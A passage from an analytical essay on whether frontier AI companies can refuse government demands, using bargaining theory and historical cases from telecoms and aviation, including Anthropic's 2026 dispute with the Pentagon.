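Some writers argue that companies should keep their autonomy, whether or not they will. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes outright nationalization and softer versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. His targets include Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in the large AI companies, and talks that administration officials have reportedly held with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares.

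Thierer sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work. Officials who part-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms, technical approaches and uses to support, and he expects competition, innovation and free speech to suffer. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

His argument depends on real competition to protect. Sitaraman and Pascal, who consider reliance on a few dominant firms a security risk, doubt that it exists. They describe monopoly or near-monopoly in advanced chips and the machines that make them, and say that only a few companies can afford to build large-scale cloud infrastructure. When they call the champions "unregulated", they mean free of rules on market structure, since tax and workplace law already apply. Thierer's worry about officials picking winners applies less to their plan for publicly owned computing and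 models than to the government buying shares, because the public systems would operate alongside private ones.

Company control also faces a democratic objection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* grants that firms normally choose the terms on which they sell, but adds that citizens have given the state its monopoly on violence and decide through elections how to use it. This argument is strong for weapons, but much weaker for requiring a company to release a model before it has finished testing it.

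### When the state starts to care

Perhaps companies have been autonomous only because governments weren't paying attention. *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an essay from the free-market foundation ECAEF, argues that governments will not accept private autonomy once AI touches military power or national security. It says the state now captures companies whose technology has become critical, rather than being captured by them. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution warned in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that officials could partly nationalize a company that missteps, or ruin it by calling it a supply-chain risk.

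Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that a government that cares more about a technology also needs its supplier more, so it would lose more by ruining that supplier. Ministers also don't control the whole state. Prospect reports that one federal appeals court sided with Anthropic over the Pentagon's measures while another ruled against it. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon when the government plainly cared about the technology.

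The reply holds up better when a company refuses a government request than when the government prohibits something. Anthropic could decline to change its contract, but it could not ignore the June order to cut off foreign nationals. The reply also depends on the government having no other supplier, but the Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors when the company refused.

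## The view that control depends on who can replace whom

Those three contracts helped the Pentagon less than one might expect. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The other companies' models were apparently not ready for the classified work that Anthropic's model was doing. The military needed months to switch, and by September 2026 it had moved about 90% of that work elsewhere.

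Details like these matter most to people who hold a third view, that control depends on how easily each side could do without the other. They expect the company and the government to bargain over each of the six decisions separately, with different results. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), states can regulate markets, restrict key inputs and impose costs, but private firms still mostly decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. On the third view, this division of control will last only as long as each side's alternatives stay the same.

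### Power and dependence

The underlying theory comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objects to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom, because power belongs to a relationship. He writes P_ab = D_ba, which means that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B badly wants something that A can provide, and less when B can get it elsewhere. The difficulty of switching also matters, so a rival model that takes six months to install is a poor alternative for a general who needs one this week.

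Dependence is usually mutual, so the Pentagon and an AI company can each have power over the other. Emerson stresses that each side keeps its power even when the two are equally powerful. Two parties that badly need each other can both extract large concessions.

According to Emerson, the weaker side can improve its position in four ways. It can care less about what the stronger side supplies, find another source, make the stronger side want more of what the weaker side offers, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by joining forces with others. The Pentagon looked for other sources, and by April 2026 generals and combatant commanders were calling small defence AI startups, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

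If AI companies all agreed to refuse the same military use, the Pentagon would have no frontier model to switch to. But each company stands to win the contract that another loses. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a similar problem with the pace of development, where a company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer.

Emerson also describes cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its own values until complying hurts less, though the balance of power stays the same. An AI company that quietly rewrites its safety policy before a negotiation may be doing this. It would seem to outsiders to have agreed with the government all along, but it would remain just as exposed to the next demand.

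### The obsolescing bargain

Dependence can also shift after the two sides make a deal. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why governments so often turned on foreign mining and oil companies they had once courted. Scholars call his reasoning the obsolescing bargain, and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets it out.

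At first the company is in the stronger position. It can invest in several countries, and it knows how to extract a mineral that the government can't extract alone, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has paid for a mine, it can't move it. Local firms learn the business and could run the mine themselves. If profits turn out higher than expected, the original terms look too generous. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine.

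The nationalisations of the early 1970s fit this account, though some companies protected themselves better than others. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

The account does much worse outside natural resources. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained relations between companies and governments, but it did not shift steadily towards governments. Where technology kept changing and companies spread production across borders, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and companies might even gain power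 over time. In Mexico's car industry, unlike Vernon's mines, the government was strongest at the start, when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and weaker once they had close ties to local firms.

Eden and colleagues conclude that the obsolescing bargain is a rare case of a more general kind of bargaining. In their account, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many separate policies, usually with several rival firms involved. A company's earlier promises to other parties also limit what it can agree to later, which matters for an AI company that has already published its safety commitments.

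### Where frontier AI fits and where it doesn't

AI companies and their partners have sunk a lot of money into computing. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Data centres, like copper mines, are hard to move. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. A company that rents its computing power has no data centre for the government to seize, but it needs steady revenue to make the enormous payments it has promised. A government that can scare away the company's customers therefore has strong leverage over it.

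Substitutes have also appeared, much as Vernon would have expected. Michael says that soldiers using the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model. He was defending a switch his department had ordered, so he is not a neutral judge. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference more to those systems' lack of tools, such as the ability to build agents, than to their models.

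The comparison with mining does not fully hold, because Vernon's companies were foreign and could choose among countries before they invested, whereas an American AI company grew up under the government it now bargains with. Vernon's last book, published in 1998, narrowed this gap by extending the problem to companies' home governments, which were also starting to ask "What have you done for me lately?" (Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

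The second difference is more serious. A copper mine keeps producing after a government seizes it, but a seized model soon goes out of date, so the government still depends on the company's researchers. Frontier AI looks much more like Kobrin's changing technologies than Vernon's mines.

Researchers may not protect the companies forever, though. Jhallard, who stresses how easily they can leave, also points out that every frontier company is trying to automate as much of its research as it can. Government coercion would ruin a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people, because they would leave. A company run by 15 executives overseeing automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. A government could then gain control by waiting. The bargain would become obsolete after all, because the company would have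 replaced the people whose departure it could once threaten. Jhallard admits that nobody knows whether automation will replace the best researchers.

### A simple model of a refusal

Suppose a government threatens to penalise a company unless it gives way on one decision, such as dropping a usage restriction. Daniel Ellsberg analysed threats of this kind in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). The target can comply or resist, and if it resists, the threatener can accept this or punish it. Four quantities are enough for a simple version:

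- P is what the penalty would cost the company.
- q is the chance that the government imposes the penalty if the company refuses.
- s is the chance that the penalty survives in court.
- C is what yielding would cost the company, for instance through staff who resign or customers who lose trust in it.

A company that refuses should expect to lose q × s × P on average, assuming that a penalty struck down in court costs it nothing. A company that yields loses C for certain. It therefore yields if

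q × s × P > C.

The numbers below are invented, with P = 10 and C = 4 throughout.

| Situation | q | s | q × s × P | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute supplier, sceptical courts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | refuses |
| Substitute supplier, sceptical courts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | yields |
| No substitute supplier, deferential wartime courts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | yields |
| Substitute supplier, deferential wartime courts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | yields |

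With these numbers, a substitute supplier or deferential courts would each be just enough to make the company yield. If the company lost 5 instead of 4 by yielding, neither would be enough alone, but both together would.

Having a substitute supplier raises q, because a government that excludes its only supplier also hurts itself. Ellsberg thinks this is the basic weakness of threats, which are hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. He suggests that a threatener can make its threat more believable by binding itself irrevocably, staking something it would lose by backing down, leaving the target unsure what a rational threatener would do, or seeming irrational. A minister who makes a threat in public, for example, stakes some reputation on it.

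A company's other customers lower P. Evidence from international sanctions suggests that P matters a great deal. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) found that threats work much better when the economic cost to the target is higher.

Even lawyers can find the value of s hard to guess. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The full appeals court may still reverse that ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings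 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A court victory can also come too late. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it can't easily win back customers who left while the judges were deciding. The model can allow for this by splitting P into P₁, which the company loses at once, and P₂, which it loses only if the penalty survives. The company then yields if q × (P₁ + s × P₂) > C. With P₁ = 3, P₂ = 7 and both probabilities at 0.5, the left side rises from 2.5 to 3.25, so the company still refuses, but by a smaller margin.

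### What the model leaves out

Agencies within a government don't always want the same thing, and one agency's need for a product can make another's threat less believable. The National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon, its parent department, was trying to drop the company. Policies can also change with administrations. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule, and moved to rescind it. A company facing a slow penalty might reasonably wait for the next election.

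Companies are divided too. Staff may resign if managers yield, which raises C, and investors may lose confidence if managers refuse, which raises P. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public during its dispute. Managers may also care more about keeping their own promises, or their jobs, than about the company's total losses.

Both sides also think about precedent. In October 2026 Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company has more reason to refuse if it expects yielding to bring further demands, and officials are more likely to carry out a threat if they expect backing down to bring further refusals. The two sides may therefore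 lose much more in the dispute than the contract is worth.

Finally, the model allows only yielding or refusing, but companies and governments often compromise. If nothing hindered bargaining and both sides knew the same facts, as Grossman and Hart assume, they would settle without a penalty. A penalty therefore suggests that one side misjudged the other or wanted to make an example of it.

Outsiders can't observe C, so they can explain any refusal afterwards by saying that whoever refused had a lot to lose by yielding. The model is more useful for predicting changes. If a substitute appears and nothing else changes, refusals should become rarer.

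### What each view predicts

We can compare the replaceability view with the instrument view (including its soft-nationalization version) and the autonomy view (which relies partly on regulatory capture) on three questions that history can help answer.

| Question | Instrument of the state | Autonomous company | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse its government? | Only briefly, or on minor matters. It complies once officials insist. | Yes, even on important matters and under threat. | Yes, while the government lacks a usable substitute or the company has enough other customers. |
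| Can a government enforce safety rules on a company it needs? | Yes, whenever it wants to, though it may waive rules that get in its way. | Rarely. Regulators defer to the company and penalties stay small. | Weakly while the company is the only supplier, and more firmly once there is a rival. |
| Does a state shareholding give the government control? | It adds little, because officials can already direct the company. | No. Managers go on deciding, and the company gains money or protection. | Only over decisions that the shares carry a vote or veto on. |

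The replaceability view needs the most careful testing, because almost any outcome can be made to fit it. An observer can explain a company's win by saying it was hard to replace and its loss by saying it was easy to replace. To test the view fairly, researchers have to decide, before looking at the result, which alternatives would have worked in time. It would count against the view if governments regularly overrode sole suppliers with little harm to themselves, if easily replaced companies regularly refused and kept their contracts, or if companies refused just as often after good substitutes arrived.

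### Disputes that leave few records

Simply counting historical cases can't settle these questions, because the disputes people know about are not a random sample. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, identified this problem in research on international sanctions. A country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin, so most successful threats should end without sanctions. Studies that look only at imposed sanctions will therefore make coercion seem less effective than it is. Drezner's statistical analysis of sanctions over economic and regulatory disputes strongly supported this.

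The same thing happens in the invented example. The company yields when the product is 8.1, so there is no penalty, no lawsuit and probably no newspaper story. It refuses when the product is 2.5 and may end up in court. A historian who found only the second case might conclude that companies usually defy their governments.

Quiet refusals distort the record in the other direction. An official may drop a request after an unpromising phone call, or never make it because the company would clearly refuse. Emerson notes that power can be observed only when one side demands something that the other resists. A company that officials don't dare to ask may have more control than one that wins a famous lawsuit, but there is much less evidence of it.

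These two errors may not cancel out, because nobody knows how common either kind of case is. The problem is worse in defence and intelligence, where both sides may have a legal duty to say nothing. Well-documented disputes can still show that a refusal or a penalty is possible, and sometimes why it happened, but they are poor evidence of how often companies give in. Cases in which a government made a threat and never carried it out deserve particular attention, because the company may have yielded or the government may have backed down.

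## Can a firm refuse its government? Evidence from telecoms

Congressional investigators, journalists and lawyers have uncovered several quiet deals between telecoms companies and governments, along with a few refusals. Governments have mostly wanted a say in how the networks run, and copies of what passes over them.

### AT&T and the threat of nationalisation

AT&T lost its early telephone monopoly when Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893, and by 1907 its market share had fallen to about half. Its new president, Theodore Vail, bought competitors and accepted government regulation of AT&T's prices, which the company had long opposed. Antitrust officials began to object in 1912. By 1913 the Post Office, under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, was also studying whether to take over the country's telephones and telegraphs.

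That December an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general three promises, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its shares in Western Union, the main telegraph company, stop buying telephone companies that competed with it directly, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. In return, the government settled its antitrust case and left AT&T in one piece. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), the settlement also diverted President Wilson from government ownership.

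Historians and regulators disagree about who gained more from the deal. Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, calls the deal regulatory capture by a company that understood the business much better than officials did. Pai argues that AT&T and the independents swapped territories, which kept local competitors in business but ended local competition. Janson and Yoo think the promises held AT&T back more than critics allow. Figures from *History of Computer Communications* partly support them. AT&T bought about 136,000 telephone stations from other companies in 1912 and 23,000 in 1914, although the drop began before Kingsbury's letter. By 1917 it was buying 132,000 a year again. Congress ended the arrangement in 1921, and over the next 13 years federal regulators approved 271 of 274 acquisitions.

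### A year of federal control

In July 1918, more than a year after the United States entered the First World War, Congress let the president take over the telephone and telegraph systems. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had warned of spies, and telegraph operators were threatening to strike. The House passed the measure by 222 votes to 4. It is unclear whether AT&T resisted. According to company legend, its president, Theodore Vail, invited the takeover, but Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president, later testified that both congressional committees had kept him out of their hearings. On the way to his first meeting with Burleson, Vail told colleagues that officials "can do what they please with us".

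Burleson had hardly anyone who could run a telephone network. He told the companies' managers to carry on as before, and from January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of eight dollars a share, paid its taxes and covered its losses. Burleson also introduced connection fees that AT&T had wanted for years, raised long-distance rates by 20% and approved higher local rates. Although AT&T had promised in 1913 to stop buying its direct competitors, Burleson ordered competing companies to merge and approved 34 consolidations. The system still lost money. *Government takeover of all telephone systems*, from purple motes, puts the government's compensation to AT&T at $9.2 million, or 13% of the company's other income for 1919.

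One company did refuse Burleson. Clarence Mackay, president of the Commercial Cable Company, would not agree to run its undersea cables jointly with those of its rival, Western Union. In December 1918, a month after the fighting ended, Burleson took the cables away from the company's leaders and had Western Union run them. When the company kept resisting, he removed its officers and directors from any supervisory role and put a member of his operating board in charge.

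Mackay and Vail both had almost no legal protection, but Mackay had a rival who already knew how to run cables, while nobody outside AT&T could run AT&T's network. This supports the view that control depends on how easily the operator can be replaced. However, Burleson also agreed with Vail that the country should have a single telephone system, so he had little reason to force anything on Vail. We can't tell what would have happened if they had disagreed.

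Federal control ended at midnight on 31 July 1919, for several reasons. The law allowed it only until the peace, a limit legislators had insisted on because they suspected Burleson of wanting to keep the network. Customers hated the higher rates. State regulators had won injunctions against the increases in ten states, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Congress's war power overrode state control. That loss gave the regulators even more reason to want the network back in private hands. Telephone workers had found that the government resisted their wage demands as firmly as AT&T had, and some struck in New England that April. AT&T and the independents lobbied hard to get their property back.

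Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run networks best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment, conditions that frontier AI does not meet. The episode supports the instrument view on the law, since Congress and the courts gave officials complete control. It gives more support to the autonomy view on daily management, because the same executives kept making most of the decisions and ended up with higher prices and fewer competitors.

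### Three telegraph companies and Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. In August 1945 the Army asked the three companies that carried most of this traffic (ITT, RCA and Western Union) to let it copy foreign governments' telegrams so that it could go on reading them in peacetime. The arrangement, codenamed SHAMROCK, passed to the National Security Agency (NSA) when President Truman created the agency in 1952, and lasted nearly 30 years in all. The Church Committee (1975), a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, made it public despite President Ford's objections.

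According to the Army's own account of its first visits, an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed to the copying unless the attorney general ruled it illegal. Three days after first setting out, the Army's men went back to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be "the only non-cooperative company". ITT's president gave way that day, on condition that the attorney general found nothing illegal, and RCA's president took much the same position. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, because the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph companies from disclosing messages.

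ITT and Western Union nevertheless began handing over telegrams within about two weeks, and RCA by early October. The Church Committee found no evidence that the attorney general had approved by then. In 1947 the companies asked for protection from prosecution, and Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised it on the president's behalf, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 Forrestal tried to get Congress to change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment, but it went no further because the Defense Department didn't want an open debate. The next defense secretary repeated the promise in 1949. Investigators found no sign that the companies ever asked again.

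The arrangement the companies had agreed to changed without their noticing. At first, people sorted the telegrams by hand and picked out foreign governments' messages. In the early 1960s RCA, and then ITT, began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which the NSA could search by computer. This let the agency pull out telegrams to, from or about Americans on its "watch list", which by the late 1960s included anti-war protesters. In the programme's last years, analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month. None of the companies asked what the agency did with the tapes, and the agency never told them.

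These facts are well established because they come from the government's own files and sworn testimony. The companies' motives are less certain. The companies denied receiving money or favours, and the committee found no evidence that they had. Senator Gary Hart pointed out that a company in their position could have threatened to stop unless the government dropped an investigation or gave it some benefit, but the committee found no sign of this either. Snider, who led the committee's SHAMROCK inquiry and later became the CIA's inspector general, accepts in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that the companies acted out of patriotism. But Snider doubted their claim that they had kept no records, because papers that the government found after the public hearing showed their top executives discussing the matter for four years.

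SHAMROCK is strong evidence for the instrument view. The companies helped for decades without being paid or, as far as anyone knows, threatened with a penalty, and against their own lawyers' advice. The replaceability view explains it less well. Each company carried different telegrams, so the Army couldn't get ITT's from RCA, yet ITT held out for only three days. It probably gave way because it didn't want to be the only company that looked unpatriotic, and because its customers would never know. In the bargaining model's terms, ITT seemed to have little to lose by yielding, and the government then reduced the risk further by promising not to prosecute.

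Ending cooperation may also have been easy. Western Union's international business handed over less than the other two companies, and its part ended in 1972 after company officials discovered that the copying was still going on. The committee recorded no retaliation. But the agency was by then getting most of its material from the other two, and the defence secretary closed the whole programme in May 1975.

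Congresswoman Bella Abzug attacked the companies' executives at a House hearing in 1976, and people who said that SHAMROCK had violated their rights sued the companies. Snider writes that companies kept working with intelligence agencies afterwards, but that lawyers became more involved and officials signed written agreements.

### The warrantless programme and Qwest

After 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect some communications of people in the United States without court warrants. The agency again needed telecoms companies, and officials again gave them legal assurances. According to the Offices of Inspectors General (2009), which reviewed the programme for Congress, former attorney general Alberto Gonzales thought it important for cooperating companies to know that the attorney general had approved the programme. Unlike the three telegraph companies in 1945,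 these firms could cite an approval that officials had given.

Qwest, a Denver telephone company, reportedly refused a government request for customers' phone records. The main source is Herbert Stern, the lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joe Nacchio. Stern said in 2006 that the government had asked for the records in 2001 without a warrant or approval from the special court that oversees surveillance. CBS News reported his account that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth complied, while Qwest decided that the request broke privacy law. BellSouth publicly denied giving the NSA bulk calling records.

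Nacchio also alleged retaliation. In February 2001, he and Qwest's government liaison, James Payne, met NSA officials about Groundbreaker, a large contract to modernise the agency's computers. Nacchio says the agency also asked Qwest to join a programme that Qwest's lawyers considered illegal, and that the company lost the work because it declined. In July 2001 the NSA gave the contract to a group called Eagle Alliance.

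No court tested this allegation. A jury convicted Nacchio of 19 counts of insider trading in 2007, but the allegation was part of a "classified defense" that the judge did not let the jury hear, ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reports. Censors blacked out much of the paperwork. Prosecutors replied that Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to Eagle Alliance, so it had shared in the contract after all. The emptywheel blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) objects that prosecutors wrote this reply in February 2007, before Nacchio made the claims it supposedly refuted. Qwest's share as a supplier may also have been much smaller than it had hoped for.

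Nacchio had an obvious motive to blame the government, because the defence argued that secret federal contracts had given good reason to expect Qwest to do well when Nacchio sold the shares. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial defense and conviction* notes that the disputed contract was worth about $200 million, far too little to explain Qwest's collapse compared with the accounting fraud that regulators alleged. This is a good reason to doubt that retaliation ruined Qwest, but the government may still have retaliated.

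The dates also differ. Stern originally placed the refusal in the autumn of 2001, after the attacks, whereas the court papers describe a request in February. Qwest may have refused two different requests, or one of the dates may be wrong. Qwest probably did turn down some request, and it kept operating until CenturyLink bought it in 2011. The claim that officials punished it remains unproven. If Stern is right that three larger carriers complied, the agency needed Qwest much less than it needed them, so officials could have punished it with little to lose.

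### Hepting and the 2008 immunity

Companies that cooperated risked lawsuits instead. In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. A retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, gave evidence about a locked room in a San Francisco exchange, where equipment received copies of internet traffic. The government asked the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker refused that July, and also rejected AT&T's claim that it was immune.

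Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008, which required courts to dismiss such lawsuits if the attorney general certified any one of several grounds. One was that the president had authorised the activity after the 2001 attacks and officials had told the company in writing that it was lawful. Another was that the company had not given the alleged help. The attorney general could keep the details secret, so the public could not tell which ground applied to AT&T. Walker dismissed the case in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

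So no court decided whether AT&T had broken the law. The same act ordered inspectors general to review the programme, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General examined what the agency had told private companies and what they had done. In 2015, *The New York Times* and ProPublica used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to identify AT&T as an especially willing partner. Their reporting makes AT&T's cooperation very likely, although Klein's evidence about the room never went to trial.

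The immunity gave AT&T protection that would outlast the officials who had asked for its help, which Forrestal couldn't give the telegraph companies. It also makes future refusals less likely, because a company that expects Congress to rescue it has less to fear from its customers' lawyers, while a company that refuses gets no such protection from officials. The episode fits both the instrument view and the autonomy view, since AT&T did what the government wanted but also got a law that saved it from potentially enormous damages.

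### Huawei and the missing refusal

Western governments have long suspected that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, could not refuse Beijing's demands. They point first to its state funding. In December 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* estimated that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support, mostly as loans, credit lines and tax breaks. Huawei replied that its grants were small and that other companies could get the same help. The total probably overstates what Huawei received, because it includes credit that state banks offered to Huawei's customers. State funding also doesn't show that Huawei obeys the government, only that it depends on public money, as American defence firms do.

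The law is more direct evidence. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep it secret. Huawei's lawyers have argued that the law does not oblige the company to build secret access into its equipment. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that Huawei had never received a request for improper access to information and would refuse one. Critics reply that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company can't count on independent courts to uphold a refusal and would have to keep the request secret.

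Britain tried to check the equipment itself. Since 2010 Huawei has paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearance examine its products. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that, because of serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, it could offer only limited assurance about the risks. British cyber-security officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. But badly written code is easier for any attacker to exploit, and a clean inspection can't rule out that a government will later order the firm to alter its equipment through a software update.

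In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited part in its 5G networks. In July it reversed the decision and ordered operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. New American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply had made its future products harder to vet. Huawei lost the business even though nobody had published proof that it spied on British networks for Beijing.

The instrument view fits Huawei's legal position well, but there is no documented order from Beijing that Huawei obeyed or refused. SHAMROCK is a reason not to read much into this lack of evidence, since three American companies kept their cooperation secret for 30 years with no law compelling them. Foreign customers gave Huawei a strong commercial reason to refuse Beijing, but it still couldn't convince them that it would. A US congressional committee was able to publish the telegraph companies' names against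 the president's wishes, but China's legislature is unlikely to expose Huawei in the same way.

### Starlink, Crimea and the Dragon threat

SpaceX is the best candidate for a company that can refuse a government. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, its satellite internet service, after Russia invaded in February 2022. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk said that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had separately ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

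Both sides agree about the refusal near Crimea, so it is good evidence that a private company can refuse an allied government during a war. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink, and Musk had little to lose there. But Musk did not refuse Washington. He said in 2023 that American sanctions on Russia stopped him from providing service in Crimea, and that he would have turned it on if President Biden had ordered it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave American officials a contract to rely on instead of Musk's goodwill.

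Two years later Musk did threaten Washington. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American vehicle then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, since Boeing's Starliner had had serious problems on its first crewed flight. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

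Trump didn't carry out his threat either. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and judged most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. SpaceX was protected because NASA had nobody else to fly its astronauts. Emerson's account of mutual dependence fits the episode well, because each side could hurt the other badly and neither did. But it is weak evidence about refusal, because Washington had not asked SpaceX to do anything. A social-media post that lasted an evening also doesn't show what Musk would have done if officials had forced the company to keep flying.

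## Can a government discipline a firm it needs? Evidence from aviation

Boeing is a better test than SpaceX of whether officials would overlook a danger to the public, because the decision to leave SpaceX's contracts alone followed a political quarrel between Trump and Musk. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners and one of the Pentagon's biggest suppliers, and two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

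### How Boeing's staff came to certify its aircraft

An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The agency delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's own engineers, who know the aircraft best. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose and managed the employees who checked its designs on the government's behalf. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

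The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was the thirteenth model of an aircraft that dated from 1967. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed it. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

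On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the moving part of the tail, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next morning MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as a different crew fought it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

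The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union a day later. The FAA did so on 13 March, and the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months.

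### What the investigators found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month inquiry and about 600,000 pages of records. It blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the committee's main factors. Career officials told investigators that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers after Boeing objected, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. Democratic staff wrote the report, and "capture" is their interpretation of these events.

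The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process handled new technology in old designs poorly. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. FAA engineers overseeing Boeing struggled to balance oversight with certification work, and the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough of the company. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, but the OIG still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

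Boeing and the FAA both argued that the MAX met the regulations. The House staff took this as evidence against the regulations, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed. Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. Frontier AI companies also do much of the safety testing of their own models, though in the United States they don't need a certificate before release.

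### The prosecution

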